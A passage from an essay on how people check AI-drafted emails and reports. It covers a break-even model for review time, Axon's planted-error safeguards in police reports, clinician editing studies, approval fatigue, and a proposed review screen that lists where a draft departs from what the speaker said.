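Here ln is the natural logarithm, and all losses are measured in minutes. If errors are rarer than the break-even rate, it is best not to check. The table applies the model to email, assuming that 10% of drafts contain a distortion and that finding one and fixing one each take 30 seconds. The losses from missing a distortion are made-up numbers.

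| Cost of missing the distortion | Break-even error rate | Best checking time | Messages sent with a distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, for an apology that sounds stiff | 11.1% | None | 10% |
| 20 minutes, for a deadline the speaker has to renegotiate | 2.6% | 41 seconds | 2.6% |
| 500 minutes, for a free repair offered to a client | 0.1% | 2 minutes 18 seconds | 0.1% |

If the agent improves so that only 5% of its drafts are distorted, the model's best checking time in the middle row falls from 41 to 20 seconds, but 2.6% of messages still go out with a distortion. A sensible reviewer uses the better agent to save time, so the recipient is no better off until the agent is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. The earlier estimate of distorted messages per day showed a larger benefit from better drafts because it assumed that reviewers would check just as carefully whatever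 the agent's error rate.

A better review screen helps the recipient. If it cuts the average time to find a distortion from 30 seconds to 15, the share of distorted messages in the middle row halves to 1.3%, and the best checking time falls to 31 seconds.

The model also assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. This is reasonable when someone can check financial figures against the accounts, but not when a speaker has forgotten mentioning Sam, because rereading the draft won't remind them of the condition. Extra time can help only if the reviewer has something to compare the draft with.

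### Flying squirrels and delayed sending

Some police departments can test whether their officers read AI drafts. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a report for the officer to correct and sign. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into the draft. Officers can't copy or submit the text until they remove the errors. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) gives a flying squirrel entering the scene as an example of such an error.

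Departments can also require officers to change a minimum amount of text. Other features include blanks for missing facts, a transcript beside the draft and a statement that the officer signs by typing their name. The guide explains how these features work but gives no evidence that they make the finished reports more accurate.

Experienced police officers missed many errors when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked them to correct reports containing planted omissions, inventions and events in the wrong order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. One error they missed was a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The article gives no detection rates, and the officers had no training in editing AI text.

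A planted error such as the flying squirrel shows only whether the officer has read the sentence it appears in. The officer could delete it and still miss a real error, such as the knife. The Federation of American Scientists article suggests planting realistic errors, because ones unlike those AI makes may be less useful. Officers could just as easily meet a minimum editing requirement without checking the facts, much as some doctors improved an AI reply but left its medical error in place.

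An email agent could occasionally plant a realistic error in a draft, such as changing "I'll try" to "I will", and refuse to send the draft until the speaker found it. Speakers would then learn how many distortions they miss. But this would annoy someone in a hurry, and a bug could send the planted error to a real person. Practice drafts would be safer, though people probably read more carefully when they know they are practising.

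Even departments that have such safeguards may not want them. Stanley reports that Axon's chief executive said most agencies wouldn't use the planted errors. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes agencies that turned off tools showing which reports AI had written. The digital rights group EFF (2025) found that a bug had at least three times let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts. Draft One didn't keep its first drafts then, so nobody could compare them with the signed reports. The 2026 guide includes a report for retained original drafts, which would make that comparison possible.

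Delayed sending is less intrusive. Many email programs can hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "Send", which helps someone who notices a mistake at that moment. An hour's delay would give Sam time to reply and the speaker time to calm down. It probably wouldn't harm the speaker's memory of the request much, since witnesses noticed about as many changes to their statements after two days as after half an hour. But a delay catches nothing unless the speaker looks at the message again, and it doesn't work for urgent messages such as "I'm outside, can you let me in?"

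### When checking costs more than writing

Dictation saves time only if checking is quick. Suppose someone speaks at 150 words a minute and types at 40. Saying the Priya request takes about 15 seconds, and typing an email of the same length takes about 56. That leaves about 41 seconds for the agent to write the draft and the speaker to check and correct it. The 41-second check in the table would use all of that time.

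In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used a program to compare AI drafts with clinicians' replies to patients. The program estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn each draft into the clinician's reply. The study used 144,000 of its 146,000 patient-clinician exchanges as training data and ran its tests on sets of 100 to 300 messages. It didn't time anyone, although the Dartmouth article based on it warns that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

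Given simple instructions, three small models wrote drafts that contained, on average, 26% of what the clinicians wrote in one set and 31% in another. Only 7% and 12% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies, so a clinician who wanted to send exactly their own reply would have had to delete nearly the whole draft. Training the models on examples built around the features of good replies raised a combined score for both measures, where 1 is a perfect match, from 0.10 to 0.14 in the first set and from 0.16 to 0.20 in the second.

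These figures make editing look worse than it probably is. A good reply that differed from the clinician's counted as wrong, and the combined score gave deletions as much weight as additions, although deleting a paragraph is faster than writing one. The models also had to guess what the clinician wanted to say, whereas a person giving spoken instructions tells the agent what to write. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if physicians need to edit less than 30% of it. Drafts from short spoken requests should usually meet that standard, but a long email about a landlord may not.

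Too many checks can also wear reviewers out. Mitchell and colleagues base their warning about approval fatigue more on argument than on measurement, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose someone sends 25 messages a day, 10% of them distorted, and a second reader flags 90% of the distorted drafts and, by mistake, 20% of the sound ones. That produces about two correct alerts a day and four or five false ones. After a week of this, many people would dismiss the alerts without reading them.

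Participants in research on oversight expected to skip some checking in everyday use. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they could "shut [their] brain off" with such systems, and another predicted that they would check only some of a long list of requirements. A ResQ user worried that they might eventually stop reviewing their emails. An agent can reduce the work of checking by asking for a careful review only when a message contains a commitment, an amount or a new recipient, and for a quick look at messages such as "Running five minutes late".

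### A review screen for Priya's email

The screen below applies these ideas to the flawed draft. It shows the email with the doubtful parts in bold:

> **To:** Priya
>
> Dear Priya, I **sincerely** apologise for the delay. The report is **complete** and I **will** send it to you on Friday. **Please let me know if you would like to schedule a call to discuss it.**

A short table below the email lists commitments first and matters of tone last. Each quotation from the speaker has a button that plays the recording.

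| In the email | What you said | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "I will send it to you on Friday" | "I'll try and get it to her Thursday, no, Friday" | Firmer promise |
| No conditions | "as long as Sam sends the figures" | Missing |
| Offer of a call | Nothing | Added |
| "The report is complete" | "basically done" | More certain |
| "I sincerely apologise" | "don't make a big thing of it" | More formal |

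For each row in the table, the speaker can restore their own meaning, edit the text or keep it as it is. The screen has no green ticks. The full transcript stays visible so that the speaker can find any difference the software missed when it filled in the table.

Software that can fill in this table correctly could also correct the draft, and should do so before the speaker sees it. The speaker would get a better email with only two lines to check: "You say you'll try to send the report on Friday" and "This depends on Sam sending the figures." The longer table would appear only when the software found a difference it couldn't resolve. Nobody has tested this screen. A fair test would be to plant distortions in drafts and count how many of them people still send when using it.
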